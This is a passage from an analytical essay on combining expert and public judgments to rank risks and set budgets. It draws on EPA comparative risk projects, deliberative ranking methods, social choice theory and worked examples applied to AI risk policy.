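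The content of articles about AI seems to affect public opinion more than their style does. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 815 Americans several pages of articles about AI. Some versions used humanlike language, such as describing how models "think", and others avoided it. The wording had little or no effect on opinions about jobs, safety testing or losing control of AI. A separate group read articles warning of AI's dangers, and their views changed substantially.

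A live event can have a similar effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard by Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised it. The audience had chosen to attend, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers, so these figures can't be applied to the general public.

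A public that never changed its mind after hearing an argument would be a worse guide. But most of the participants whose views changed had heard mainly one side, and all three teams measured opinions straight afterwards, so we can't tell from these studies whether the changes would last a week or withstand a good reply from someone who disagreed.

### Polls, votes and considered judgments

Officials can use a poll to learn which harms people mind and whether a policy will meet resistance, but a poll can't authorise the policy. The pollster chooses the questions, and respondents usually don't have to say what they would give up in return. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that many respondents hold hopeful and fearful views of AI at once. Those mixed views are reasonable, but a minister can't tell from them what to do first.

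A vote has more authority because every eligible citizen can take part, everyone knows the result will count, and voters can reverse it later. Elections combine many issues, however, so someone who prefers one party's plans for AI may vote for another because of taxes. A referendum on a single question, like the recent local votes on data centres, avoids that problem. But Harvey Brooks, whose work Fiorino reviewed, thought referendums unsuitable for technical disputes. He suggested juries or citizens' commissions, where lay people could study the issue in depth and question experts, away from lobbyists and the media.

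People who deliberate in this way reach a judgment after studying evidence and hearing objections, which neither a poll nor an election requires. Their conclusion is valuable advice because it is good evidence of what the public might think if it had the time. But they are few and unelected, so their conclusion doesn't bind everyone else.

More information won't always produce a single public ranking, either. Imagine three equally large groups of well-informed voters:

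| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fraud | Weapons | Job loss |
| B | Weapons | Job loss | Fraud |
| C | Job loss | Fraud | Weapons |

Two-thirds of these voters rank fraud above weapons, two-thirds rank weapons above job loss, and two-thirds rank job loss above fraud. Whichever risk the government addresses first, a majority would have preferred another. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and it can affect a panel of experts just as easily. When opinions are divided like this, the winner depends on which voting rule someone chooses.

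### Why legislatures don't settle the question

Elected legislatures may already have decided whose priorities govern. Senator Moynihan wrote in EPA Journal that the country's environmental policy could only be the sum of the laws Congress had passed, and those laws followed public concern more closely than expert rankings. According to McCloskey, environmentalists tended to think the statutes left nothing to discuss.

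In practice the statutes left a great deal for EPA to decide. McCloskey reports that about 600 chemicals in pesticides were suspected of causing cancer or birth defects. EPA had banned 32 of them and was investigating a couple of dozen a year. At that pace, the rest would take more than 20 years, so whoever chose the order was choosing who would remain exposed into the next century. Few voters are likely to have had an opinion on the order, and an election could not have settled it.

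Legislators delegate such choices because they lack the time and technical knowledge to make them. Fiorino, drawing on the political scientist Theodore Lowi, argued that each expansion of American government over the previous century had led to demands for wider representation. Since the Second World War, the growth had been in administrative agencies, where people now most wanted a say.

An AI law would probably raise the same difficulty. If a legislature ordered a regulator to prevent serious harm from AI, the regulator would still have to decide whether to start with cloned-voice fraud or with models that can help people make biological weapons. It could invite public comment, but Fiorino observed that at the national level, interest groups and professional participants usually speak for the public. The regulator might therefore hear from very few of the people whose priorities it was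 trying to learn.

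## Procedures in which experts and lay people rank together

In 1990, the EPA's scientific advisers urged the agency to help states that wanted to rank their own environmental risks. Dozens of states, cities and tribes later did so, many with EPA money. In *Comparative Risk* (1997), Debra Gutenson, a senior analyst in the EPA division that promoted the projects, counted 39 that were finished or under way. Grant applicants had to promise extensive public participation, but they could decide who sat on which committee and who did the ranking.

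### Vermont

Vermont gave the public committee in its risk-ranking project unusual power. Richard Minard, who directed the project, describes it in *A focus on risk* (1991). State employees formed three technical groups, which studied the same problems for their effects on health, ecosystems and quality of life. A 20-member Public Advisory Committee decided which problems to study, approved the methods and made the final ranking. A steering committee of department heads had formal authority over the project but never met.

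*Comparative Risk Projects* (Konisky, 1999), which compares such rankings, lists the members as elected officials, representatives of business and environmental groups, scientists, academics and members of the general public.

The committee began by asking residents which environmental problems worried them and why. It held 11 public forums and received more than 400 survey replies, Minard recalled in Resources (1996), the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future. The committee turned the residents' reasons into seven criteria for quality of life: a problem's fairness and its effects on the look of the land, outdoor recreation, people's finances, peace of mind, community ties and future generations.

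The committee then used what residents had told it to change the technical groups' list of problems. This took several meetings and ballots, and the technical groups appealed the result before everyone agreed on a list. While the technical groups wrote their reports, outside specialists gave the committee three training sessions on ecosystems, health and economics. The technical groups then spent a full weekend briefing the members on their findings. Members also held a second round of forums to learn how residents would rank some of the problems after hearing the evidence.

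In the informal survey, residents worried most about contaminated drinking water and least about indoor air pollution and radon. After a year of study, the committee ranked indoor air among the state's greatest risks and drinking water in the middle. The table compares the committee's health ranking with two expert rankings, one from the EPA's regional office for the Pacific Northwest and one from Arizona, using results Konisky published.

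| Problem | Vermont committee (1 = worst, 10 = least bad) | EPA regional experts | Arizona experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air | 1 | High | High (radon, tobacco smoke) |
| Outdoor air | 4 | High to medium | High to low, depending on pollutant |
| Drinking water | 5 | Medium to high | Medium |
| Hazardous waste | 8 | Medium-low to low | Low |
| Pests and pesticides | 10 | High | Low (farmworkers only) |

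The Vermont committee's rankings of indoor air, drinking water and waste were much closer to the experts' rankings than to those from its own survey. The largest gap was over pesticides, but the two groups of experts also disagreed with each other about pesticides, and the three projects had defined the problem differently.

The Vermont case does not establish that studying the evidence turns a lay ranking into an expert one. The survey respondents were not the people who made the ranking, and Minard gives no ranking by the committee's members from before their training. Vermont's technical groups had also taken much of their data on indoor air from earlier projects, so the committee and the experts elsewhere were relying partly on the same figures and would probably have shared any errors in them.

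The members went beyond the technical groups' outlook, though, and ranked the problems for quality of life as well as health, using criteria that residents had supplied. On health alone, solid waste came ninth of ten, but the project's analysis found that landfills mainly harmed aesthetics, fairness and peace of mind, which a count of illnesses would have missed.

Finally, the committee combined its rankings for health, ecosystems and quality of life into a single list. It used no formula, which Minard thought wise. He pointed out that legislatures combine different kinds of goals every time they pass a budget. But without a formula, an outsider can't work out how much the committee cared about fairness compared with illness, or what it would have decided if one of the estimates had been different.

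A new governor took office in January 1991, and his administration merged the project's second half, which was meant to produce an action plan, into an internal efficiency review. Later that year, Minard judged the effect on policy "positive but still small". Gutenson later credited the project with a new indoor air programme at the state's health department. The programme was a modest achievement, but it addressed the problem residents had worried about least, so a government following the survey would have been unlikely to start there.

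### Washington and California

Washington's Environment 2010 project is the usual example of a ranking that changed the law. The Washington Department of Ecology's *Environment 2010* (1989) evaluates 23 environmental threats in 967 pages. Few volunteers probably read it all, but the department also published a citizen's guide. The project ranked air pollution high, and the state held large "environmental summits" to build support for action. In 1991 the state passed a comprehensive clean air law, which Minard and Gutenson both attribute to the project.

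Legislators certainly knew about the ranking. The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5060* (1991), a separate bill on environmental policy, opens with a finding that the project had identified several priority threats. But Congress had amended the federal Clean Air Act the year before, requiring every state to do more about air pollution, so Washington might well have passed a clean air law without the ranking.

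The evidence on budgets is also mixed. Minard reports that when Washington's Department of Ecology had to save money, it used what it had learned from the project to choose the least harmful cuts instead of cutting every programme equally. Yet in 1999, a bill in the state legislature proposed that a commission use the same reports to compare environmental programmes' budgets with the relative risks. Its sponsors presumably thought that ten years of rankings had not made spending match the risks.

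California's organisers started with a more conventional plan. According to the National Academies' *Six Cases in Risk Analysis and Characterization* (1996), three technical committees would rank risks to health, ecosystems and social welfare. Other committees would consider what to do about the risks, and a two-day public symposium would then combine the rankings. Critics objected that the technical rankings would contain policy choices from the start. For example, an estimate of total cases across the state does not show whether most of them occur in one neighbourhood.

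The organisers changed the plan by adding a committee on environmental justice, bringing critics of conventional risk analysis into the project and having the committees exchange ideas as they worked. The new committee wanted the project to consider equity and pollution prevention. Equity counted in the rankings, but pollution prevention did not become a criterion. Despite their members' very different backgrounds, the technical committees reached a surprising amount of agreement.

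The agreement did not extend to people who had not taken part. Some trade organisations complained to the press and the governor's office that the project downplayed science in favour of people's "values, opinion, fears, and anxieties". The statewide advisory committee decided not to combine the three rankings, partly because some people regarded the social welfare ranking as unscientific. It was an election year, and the state released the report without publicising it. The state apparently never used the rankings to set priorities.

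Some people who attacked the project from outside had also taken part in it. The National Academies thought this could make such exercises harder to organise in future, because volunteers had spent a lot of time reaching agreement with people they usually opposed, and then saw politicians set the result aside.

### What 39 rankings had in common

In *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis*, Konisky (2001) compared 39 rankings of health risks from national, regional, state and local projects. No two projects used exactly the same list of problems, so he merged similar problems into broad categories. He then converted every ranking to high, medium or low, and scored these 3, 2 and 1. Indoor air pollution came first, outdoor air pollution second and lead third. Hazardous waste, which Americans had told pollsters was the most serious environmental problem, tied for ninth of 13.

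Citizens seldom made these particular rankings, so the rankings give much weaker support than they seem to for the idea that citizens who study the subject reach the experts' conclusions. Konisky explains in an earlier paper that technical committees usually ranked the health risks, while public committees more often made the overall ranking. Vermont and Minnesota were among the few exceptions. Many of the technical committees had also started from the EPA's 1987 list and, later, its guidebook. Konisky offers the combined list only as a benchmark.

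The director of California's project said that people kept citing Washington's clean air law, but that he had seen no report of similar results from the newer projects. Gutenson replied that Hawaii had set up an indoor air programme and begun testing children for lead, that Ohio's governor had allocated $500,000 to environmental education, and that a river clean-up in Norfolk, Virginia, had attracted almost $1 million.

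These are small sums for environmental policy. Gutenson argued that change usually comes slowly and that the most valuable result was partnership between agencies, companies and residents who had never worked together. She may be right, but her argument is hard to test, since almost any project whose participants were still talking to each other at the end could count as a success.

### The Carnegie Mellon method

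The organisers of most state projects couldn't tell whether a second committee, given the same evidence, would have produced the same ranking. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh designed a procedure that makes this possible to check. It has six steps:

1. Specialists define the risks and sort them into categories that people can sensibly compare.
2. They choose the attributes that matter, such as expected deaths, the number of injuries or how well science understands the risk.
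3. They write a short summary sheet on each risk, always in the same format and covering the same attributes.
4. Each participant studies the sheets and ranks the risks alone, by two different routes.
5. Participants discuss the risks in small groups and agree on a group ranking.
6. Each participant ranks the risks alone once more, which shows whether people accepted the group's ranking or merely gave way.

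The two routes in the fourth step are the most distinctive part of the procedure. In the holistic route, a participant reads the sheets and ranks the risks directly. In the multiattribute route, she says how much weight each attribute deserves, and the researchers calculate a ranking from those weights.

Suppose a parent is comparing bus crashes with infectious disease at a school. On invented scales from 0 to 10, bus crashes score 6 for deaths, 3 for illness and injury, and 8 for how little pupils can do to protect themselves. Infections score 3, 9 and 4. She gives the attributes weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the scores are

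- bus crashes: 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.5
- infections: 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.0.

But when she ranked the risks directly, she put infections first. She has to decide which answer she believes. She may realise that she had forgotten how often buses crash, and change her ranking. Or she may decide that she cares more about illness than she had said, and change her weights. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, infections lead by 5.6 to 5.2, which matches her direct ranking.

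Unlike an opinion poll, the method also gives participants roughly the same beliefs about each risk, because everyone reads the same sheets. The disagreements that remain should therefore mostly concern how much each attribute matters.

The researchers tested the procedure on 22 health and safety risks at a fictional middle school. They gave participants a large chart that ranked the risks separately on each attribute, to help them keep all the attributes in mind. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) reports how 218 people used the procedure. The two routes gave reasonably consistent rankings, both for individuals and for groups. Participants were highly satisfied with how their groups reached decisions and with the results.

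Different individuals and groups also produced similar rankings, even though they did not always agree on the importance of the attributes. This suggests that disputes over values need not prevent a joint ranking. If one risk is worse than another on nearly every attribute, people who weight the attributes quite differently will still rank it higher. But consistency and agreement were lower for one set of risks, which Morgan and colleagues describe as high-variance, so the good results depend partly on which risks are being ranked.

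All 218 participants were risk managers, who compare hazards for a living, so their success doesn't show that people without that background can do the same. In *Ecological Risk Ranking* (2004), Willis, DeKay and colleagues extended the method to damage to nature and tried it on 23 lay people, who ranked ten hazards in a fictional Midwestern county. The researchers chose the 20 attributes on the sheets using earlier studies of what lay people consider when they judge risks. A group of 23 is large enough to test whether lay people can work through the procedure, but far too small to show how the public would rank the hazards.

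Later work applied the method to real threats instead of fictional places. *Comparing Homeland Security Risks Using a Deliberative Risk Ranking Methodology* (2013), a doctoral dissertation at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, used it to rank hazards that the US Department of Homeland Security manages. It again found enough consistency, agreement and satisfaction to suggest that the method suits such hazards.

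None of these measures shows that a ranking is correct. If a sheet overstated the danger from radon by a factor of ten, every group that read it might rank radon too high, agree with the other groups and be satisfied with the result. Agreement between groups shows that the ranking doesn't depend on who took part, but its accuracy still depends on the sheets.

### Alternating analysis and deliberation

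In the Carnegie Mellon method, specialists do most of the analysis before the participants arrive. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) proposed bringing people in earlier. It distinguished analysis, which uses systematic methods to answer factual questions, from deliberation, in which people discuss an issue and weigh it together. Agencies had tended to finish the analysis before starting deliberation, but the committee wanted agencies to alternate between the two.

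The committee reasoned that judgments enter at every stage, from formulating the problem and selecting the options and outcomes to study, to gathering and summarising the information. If an analyst alone decides to count cancers and leave out birth defects, that choice influences the ranking, and a public meeting about the finished figures comes too late to change it. Under its proposal, the people affected would help decide what to study, analysts would study it, and the results would go back for discussion, which might raise new questions for the analysts.

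One of the report's six case studies describes this process in detail at the Florida Power Corporation, which was looking for a site for a large coal-fired power plant in the late 1980s. The company set up an advisory group of eight prominent people, including local officials, academics, an environmental lawyer and representatives of environmental and business groups. Consultants separately asked the company's staff and the advisers what made a site good or bad and how much each criterion should count. The table shows some of the weights, out of roughly 100.

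| Criterion | Company at first | Advisers | Company afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to wetlands | 54 | 15 | 14 |
| Effect on surface water | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| Closeness to land already disturbed | Not used | 19 | 11 |
| Effect on the county's tax base | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| Closeness to urban areas | 6 | 0 | 11 |

The advisers added the criterion about disturbed land because they feared that a remote site would encourage sprawl. The company's staff read their reasons, adopted the criterion and moved most of their other weights towards the advisers', but moved further away on urban areas. The consultants then applied each group's weights to 172 areas, selecting 59 with the advisers' weights and 57 with the company's. Fifty-five areas were on both lists. The consultants collected more detailed data only on the remaining areas, and the groups repeated the process until they had chosen a site,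 after which licensing went ahead without opposition.

In Florida, the company changed its mind most. It first gave wetlands more than half the total weight, over three times as much as a group that included environmentalists did. The professionals there learned that they had misjudged what outsiders valued, whereas the obvious reading of the Vermont case is that lay people learned from experts.

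The case has limits as a model for ranking risks. The advisers were eminent people the company had brought in, not a sample of Floridians, and they were considering where to build the plant, not whether to build it. The committee also did not present any of its six cases as a complete success. In the California project, for instance, alternating between analysis and discussion clarified the disagreements but did not reduce them.

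### Citizens' panels on AI

Several organisations have asked members of the public to deliberate about AI. In 2019, citizens' juries met in Coventry and Manchester, England, each with 18 members selected to reflect the local population. Over five days, the jurors heard from and questioned specialists, and considered whether they would prefer an accurate AI system that can't explain its decisions or a less accurate one that can.

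The jurors' answers depended on what the AI system was for. They favoured accuracy when it diagnosed strokes or matched kidney donors with patients, but valued explanations at least as much when it screened job applicants or helped decide which offenders should enter a rehabilitation programme. Britain's data protection regulator, which had helped to commission the juries, drew on their answers in its guidance for organisations that use AI to make decisions.

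Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a larger online exercise in 2023. About 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read briefing material, discussed chatbots in small groups and put questions to experts. As is standard in a deliberative poll, they answered the same survey before and afterward. Majorities found it acceptable for chatbots to behave in humanlike ways or use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew about it.

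These exercises suggest that people without technical training can discuss trade-offs in AI and give reasons for their conclusions. Neither produced a ranking of risks, because the organizers didn't ask for one. The juries considered one trade-off in four settings. Meta asked how chatbots should behave, so participants who were more concerned about cyberattacks or job losses had little opportunity to say so.

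The multiattribute method of calculating a ranking assumes that an attribute has the same weight for every risk. The juries' answers suggest that this assumption may not hold, since jurors cared much more about explanations when the decision concerned a job than when it concerned a stroke. If AI users' concern for fairness or consent also varies with the decision, a single weight for each would misrepresent their views. Having participants rank the risks directly as well would help to reveal the problem, because the direct and calculated rankings would then disagree.

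### Does deliberation make lay people agree with experts?

Vermont's ranking suggests that evidence can change how lay people rank risks, at least when the disagreement is mainly about facts. Few residents probably knew how much radon was in their basements, and the evidence gave them a good reason to move it up the list. Rankings will probably change less when people already know the facts and object to something else, such as who bears the risk.

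Experts may rank AI bias higher than the public does because they consider it more likely. If so, showing lay participants the evidence on bias should move it up their ranking. If they accept the evidence and still rank bias lower, the disagreement more likely reflects a difference in values. Recording participants' likelihood estimates and rankings before and after deliberation could distinguish the two explanations.

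It would also need a comparison group. Suppose a panel of 100 people meets in March, and by June its members worry more about cyberattacks. A large attack in May could have had the same effect on everyone. The organisers could check this by surveying another 100 people, selected in the same way, who did not attend.

A shift towards the experts' ranking is not always a sign of success, because lay people may be deferring to a confident speaker or to whichever side had more time. If the aim were only to reproduce the experts' ranking, it would be enough to ask the experts. Citizens add most when they change which harms count in the ranking, as Vermont's residents did with fairness and peace of mind.

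### Who writes the briefing

Whoever writes the summary sheets has more influence over the ranking than any participant. In the experiment with the car that wouldn't start, even mechanics mostly failed to notice which causes were missing. A citizens' panel given no sheet on the concentration of power would probably not notice the omission either.

Vermont gave its members some protection by letting them change the list of problems and approve the methods before the analysts began. The National Academies quote an earlier committee's recommendation that agencies make the whole process of developing models for ranking hazardous waste sites "as open as possible", with both technical specialists and the people affected taking part.

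Neutral authors would be harder to find for AI, because many of the likely candidates work for AI companies or chose their field because AI's dangers worried them. People from both groups could write each sheet together and record the points they can't agree on. Participants could also call their own witnesses. Both remedies take time, and a sheet full of disagreements is harder to use than one with a single number.

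### Whether it can keep up

Vermont's committee took about a year to produce its ranking, and the Florida company took more than 18 months to choose a site. AI systems can change far more than a river or a landfill over such a period, so the evidence on a panel's summary sheets might be out of date before the panel finishes its ranking. Expert surveys have the same problem. The Delphi study appeared nine months after its panel gave its first ratings.

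The weights should last longer than the estimates. If the parent in the earlier example has settled on weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and a new vaccine cuts the illness score for infections from 9 to 5, nobody has to call her back. The score for infections falls to

0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.0,

and bus crashes, at 5.2, move into first place. In the same way, an agency could ask a panel for its weights once every year or two and recalculate the ranking whenever specialists revise an estimate. Vermont's committee, which combined its lists without a formula, left nothing that officials could recalculate.

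The shortcut fails when a new harm doesn't fit the existing attributes. A panel that had never considered emotional dependence on chatbots would have given it no weight, so recalculating the ranking would not move it up. The agency would need to reconvene the panel, which may have disbanded. In the 1980s, the EPA ran local projects in five areas, at a cost of more than $1 million each. Gutenson reports that their advisory committees usually disbanded when the projects ended, and that there was no lasting improvement in local decision-making.

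### Whether anyone has to listen

None of the three state committees could change a budget or a law. They depended on officials who had other reasons for acting and who sometimes left. Vermont's committee was more credible because it was independent of the governor's office, but Minard admitted that this independence also deprived the project of the attention a governor can attract. The next administration had not asked for the ranking it received.

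Gutenson advised involving anyone who could stop a project from succeeding, from the very beginning. California shows that taking part doesn't bind people to the result. A company that expects a ranking to lead to regulation can join the panel, argue its case and still lobby the governor afterwards. The National Academies noted that such lobbying, when it succeeds, is especially damaging after a deliberation, because the other participants learn that they wasted their time.

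A legislature could delegate the decision to the panel, but then 20 or 100 unelected people would set priorities for everyone else. More modestly, the agency could promise, before the panel meets, to reply publicly to each of its main conclusions. Officials could still reject the ranking, but they would have to explain why.

### Using the method on a list of AI risks

The Delphi study's 24 risks are an obvious starting list, but some, such as competition between developers, cause others on the list. Participants who ranked both competition and the unsafe systems it produces would count some of the same harm twice. The specialists could instead describe events or conditions that people might experience, such as a cyberattack that cuts off a region's electricity or software that wrongly denies people welfare payments, and mention competition on the sheet for each harm it makes more likely.

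The list would also have to be shorter. With 24 risks and the 20 attributes that Willis and colleagues used, participants would face 480 pieces of information, compared with 200 for the ten hazards in the fictional county. Different groups could rank overlapping sets of about ten risks, and the organisers could use the shared risks to combine the results.

Besides deaths and injuries, the panel could easily reuse Vermont's criteria of fairness and future generations, the second of which would give some weight to people who can't attend. It would also need attributes for harms that aren't illnesses, such as the loss of democratic control, and one for whether society could recover. The EPA's advisers judged damage to ecosystems in a similar way, by how large an area a problem affects and how long recovery would take. Each sheet should also list the safeguards assumed, since the Delphi panel's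 estimates fell sharply when its members imagined further precautions.

The probabilities would be the hardest part to fill in. A sheet on school buses can use years of accident records, but one on dangerous AI capabilities would have to set the Delphi panel's estimate of catastrophe beside the far lower ones from forecasting tournaments, which used stricter definitions. Participants would have to decide which estimates to believe before they could decide how much the risk concerned them. Because the sheets would no longer give everyone the same beliefs, the method would lose part of its advantage over a poll.

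Such evidence may not support a full ranking from 1 to 24. The Department of Homeland Security had a similar problem when it compared terrorism, drug smuggling, invasive species and other threats that cross the border, which differ enormously in likelihood and harm. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how the department adapted the method to reach consensus on which threats stood out. For AI, agreement on the four or five risks that most need attention would be useful even if nobody could defend the order of the others.

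The organisers could also run several groups at once to test whether uncertainty about the probabilities explains disagreements over priorities. Half the groups would receive sheets with the higher estimates of catastrophe and half the lower ones, and everyone would know that experts disagree. If the groups with different sheets chose different risks, the dispute would be mainly about evidence, and funding better forecasts or safety tests might help to settle it. If groups with identical sheets chose different risks, more research on the probabilities would be unlikely to lead them to agree.

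## Rules for acting on two conflicting rankings

An official can't decide where to spend the next dollar from a ranking of risks alone, even one that everybody accepts. EPA's scientific advisers recommended looking for the greatest risk reduction, which may not come from spending on the largest risk. Suppose risk A has an expected harm of 1,000 units and risk B has 200, and the same amount of money would cut A by 1 percent or B by 10 percent. Spending it on A would prevent 10 units of harm, while spending it on B would prevent 20.

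Al Alm, a former EPA deputy administrator, made the same point in EPA Journal in 1991: managers must ultimately rank "relative risk reduction potential". He had faced the problem in 1984, when Congress greatly expanded the hazardous waste programme and he had to accommodate the expansion while also helping older programmes that had lost funding. EPA had no procedure for such choices and made them with little analysis.

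Additional spending on B eventually prevents less than spending on A would. If every further 10 units cuts what remains of B by another 10 percent, the second batch prevents 18 and the third 16.2. The eighth would prevent only 9.6, less than the first batch would prevent on A, so after 70 units the money should go to A.

In *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*, Hammitt accepts ranking risks by size as a shortcut when the largest risks are also the ones that each dollar reduces most. Otherwise, officials need to know what each measure costs, how well it works and whether it creates new risks.

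When nobody knows how well a measure works, trying it can be worthwhile even if it will probably do worse than the alternative. Hammitt's example is cleaning up waste sites. Suppose there are ten sites, and a standard method removes 80 percent of the risk at each. A new method has a 50 percent chance of removing all the risk everywhere and a 50 percent chance of removing none. Using the standard method throughout removes the equivalent of 8 sites' risk. Trying the new method at one site, then using whichever works better at the other nine, removes on average

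0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (9 × 0.8) = 8.6.

A safety measure that many AI companies could copy might be worth testing for the same reason.

Cox (2009) explains in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* that even funding measures in order of cost-effectiveness may not give the best combination when their effects are uncertain and correlated. Suppose the top two measures both rely on AI companies reporting accidents honestly. If the companies conceal accidents, both measures fail. An official who wants to be fairly sure of achieving something might instead choose the first and third, if the third doesn't rely on those reports.

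### Four ways to divide a budget

Imagine a government has $100 million to spend on three AI risks. The figures below are invented and measure all three kinds of harm in the same unit.

| Risk | Experts' rank | Public's rank | Harm prevented by each $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted weapons | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Biased decisions | 2 | 3 | 8 for the first $40 million, then 4 |
| Voice-cloning fraud | 3 | 1 | 6 for the first $30 million, then 1 |

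Neither ranking shows how much money each risk should get. Driesen points out that the order of tasks and the amount to spend on each are separate choices. A lawyer equally committed to two clients may spend longer on an antitrust case than on a simple divorce because the antitrust case takes more work. Suppose the government turns a ranking into a budget by giving $60 million to the first risk, $30 million to the second and $10 million to the third.

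The government could follow the experts' order, follow the public's, or average each risk's two ranks. Averaging puts weapons first (1.5), fraud second (2) and bias third (2.5). Under a fourth rule, the government would guarantee $20 million to each group's first choice, then spend the remaining $60 million wherever it would prevent the most harm.

| Rule | Weapons | Bias | Fraud | Harm prevented |
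|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' order | $60m | $30m | $10m | 48 |
| Public's order | $30m | $10m | $60m | 38 |
| Average rank | $60m | $10m | $30m | 44 |
| Guaranteed shares | $20m | $50m | $30m | 60 |

Under the experts' order, people who fear fraud would complain that their greatest worry gets the least money. Under the public's order, experts would object that the last $30 million spent on fraud prevents only 3 units of harm but could prevent 24 if spent on bias. People denied jobs or loans by biased software would object to both the public's order and the average, because both give the least money to bias, where it would do the most good.

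The guarantee prevents the most harm of the four. Dropping the guarantee and spending the whole budget where it is most effective would prevent 62 units, only 2 more, but would leave nothing for weapons, the experts' greatest worry. The experts might still object that weapons get the smallest share under the guarantee.

The guarantee works well here partly because it is small. If each first choice were guaranteed $40 million, the total would fall to 47, slightly less than under the experts' order. Fischhoff (2013) warns that systematic priority setting can spread resources too thin, and generous guarantees make that more likely. They also give people a reason to misstate their views. Fraud would get $30 million even without a guarantee, so the public could gain by claiming to worry most about something that would otherwise get nothing.

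The public should also notice that experts control the other $60 million, because it is allocated according to their estimates of how much harm each measure prevents.

### Why averaging ranks is unreliable

If experts rank risk A above risk B and the public ranks B above A, a rule that gives one point for first place and none for second produces a tie. With a third risk, C, the rule could give two points for first place, one for second and none for third. The table shows two ways the groups might rank all three.

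| Experts | Public | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B, C, A | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| A, C, B | B, A, C | 3 | 2 | 1 |

B wins in the first case and A in the second. Neither group has changed its mind about A and B, and C comes last both times.

An official who writes the list could use this to choose the winner without changing which risks the list covers. Suppose A is weapons and B is fraud. If the official splits fraud into fraud against individuals and fraud against companies, and each group ranks the two parts next to each other, we get the first case and fraud against individuals wins. If the official instead splits weapons into biological and chemical weapons, we get the second case and biological weapons win.

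Splitting a risk into parts can also lower its ranking, since each part is smaller than the whole. Hammitt observes that air pollution might rank high as a single item, while some of its component pollutants would rank high and others low. He knows of no principle for deciding how finely to divide risks. By 1991, teams comparing environmental problems had used lists of 18 to 31 items, according to EPA Journal. The Delphi study's list of 24 AI risks includes "weapons and cyberattacks" as one item, though another team could reasonably have split it in two.

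A cleverer scoring system wouldn't remove the difficulty. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of several modest conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets them out. In plain terms, the method must:

- work whatever rankings people submit
- always produce an order, which majority voting fails to do in Condorcet's paradox
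- put A above B if everyone does
- not simply copy one person's ranking every time
- decide between A and B using only how people rank those two.

A points system fails the last condition, as the table shows. If we treat the experts and the public as two voters, always following the same one meets every condition except the ban on copying one voter. A government that wants to listen to both groups using only their rankings has to give up one of the other conditions.

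Some economists would give up the last condition. Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, calls it unjustifiably strong and argues that a modified version removes the impossibility. This argument has some merit, because if the public ranks C between B and A, it may prefer B to A more strongly than if the two were adjacent. But we can't infer this from C's position when an official created C by splitting off part of B.

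Another way to avoid this problem is to collect more than ranks. Arrow left out the strength of people's preferences because he thought nobody could meaningfully compare it between people. If experts and the public grade each risk on a shared scale, adding C need not change the comparison between A and B. But both groups must mean the same thing by each grade, and the Delphi panel's trouble with its five levels of harm suggests that even experts find this hard.

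### Estimates from experts, weights from the public

A more promising proposal is for experts to estimate how much harm each measure would prevent, the public to decide how much each kind of harm counts, and officials to multiply the two. In the model of beliefs and weights, this combines the experts' beliefs with the public's weights.

British regulators have used a simple version. HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005) gave departments a benchmark of £1 million to £1.5 million for preventing an accidental death. It noted evidence that people would pay more to avoid deaths they especially feared, such as those from cancer, and that the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, was using a multiple of two for cancer. If scientists estimated that a rule would prevent ten cancer deaths, the rule would be worth £20 million to £30 million. Critics could dispute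 the estimate of deaths prevented separately from the multiple, which they can't do with a single ranking.

The proposal works best when experts broadly agree on the estimates and the harms are easy to describe, but it works badly for rare catastrophes. In the invented budget, the fourth rule allocated $20 million to weapons because each $10 million prevented 3 units of harm. If the true figure were 9, the same rule would allocate $80 million to weapons and nothing to bias. Experts' estimates of AI catastrophes differ by far more than a factor of three, so choosing whose estimate to use could matter more than the weights the public chooses.

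Experts also make value judgments when they choose what to estimate. HM Treasury quotes an observation that some experts define risk as lost life expectancy, others as the probability of premature death, and others as the total number of deaths. Suppose one hazard kills ten people who would each have lived another 8 years, and another kills four who would each have lived another 50. The first causes more deaths, but the second takes away more years of life (200 rather than 80). An expert who reports only one of these totals has chosen which hazard looks worse. The public therefore needs to choose the measure before the experts start work.

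Unfairness is even harder to include in a ranking, because people can define it in several ways. Graham and Richardson warn in *Ranking Risk Inequities* that it will be hard to agree on how to include fairness if subtle differences between plausible definitions radically change the rankings.

The public's weights may be unreliable too. In an experiment Hammitt describes, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people that a disease would kill 600. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72 percent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When a second group saw the same options described in terms of deaths, 78 percent preferred the gamble. In another survey, people said they would pay about $59 in higher prices to save 2,000 birds from waste-oil ponds, the same for 20,000 birds, and $71 for 200,000. They may have been paying to stop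 a practice they disliked, regardless of how many birds it killed. An official who divided the payment by the number of birds would get a weight per bird that varied about 80-fold.

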